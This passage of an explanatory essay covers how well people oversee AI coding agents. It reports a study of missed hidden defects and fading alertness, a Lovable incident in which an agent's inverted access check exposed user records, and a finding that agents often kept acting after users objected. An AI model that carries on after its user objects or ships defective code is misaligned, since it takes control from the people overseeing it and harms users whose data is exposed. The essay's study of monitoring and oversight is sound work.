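People often miss defects in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only the basics, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a mentor's confidence would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

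Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

Alertness seems to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits the worry that a mentor who hears from a mostly reliable system once a week would become less alert.

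The same weakness appears in real incidents, where more is at stake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, which blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications shipped with the error undetected, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Noticing a problem in time doesn't always help, because the agent may not stop. In 25 of the study's 42 failures of intervention, the agent carried on, or did more of the same, after the user had objected.

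### Two rates to measure

Let m be the share of dangerous cases in which the learner acts without asking, and w the share of its questions in dangerous cases that get a wrong answer or one that comes too late. The chance that a dangerous case goes wrong is then

m + (1 − m) × w

if acting alone always ends badly. With both rates at 1%, this is 1.99%, and the chance of getting through 100 dangerous cases is about 13%. A 99% chance requires a combined rate of about 1 in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 planted dangerous cases without a single failure.

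The conditions of the test matter as much as its size. The designer has to fix the detector's threshold before changing the conditions, for instance by moving a diagnostic program to a hospital with different scanners, because a threshold tuned on the new images would make m look too low. To count late answers, the testers need to record the last moment when somebody could have stopped each action. The planted cases also have to be about as rare as real ones, or the mentor will be more alert than usual and w will look too low. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, planting 30,000 cases requires 30 million cases in total, which is feasible for a program that handles millions of requests a day but not for a surgical robot.
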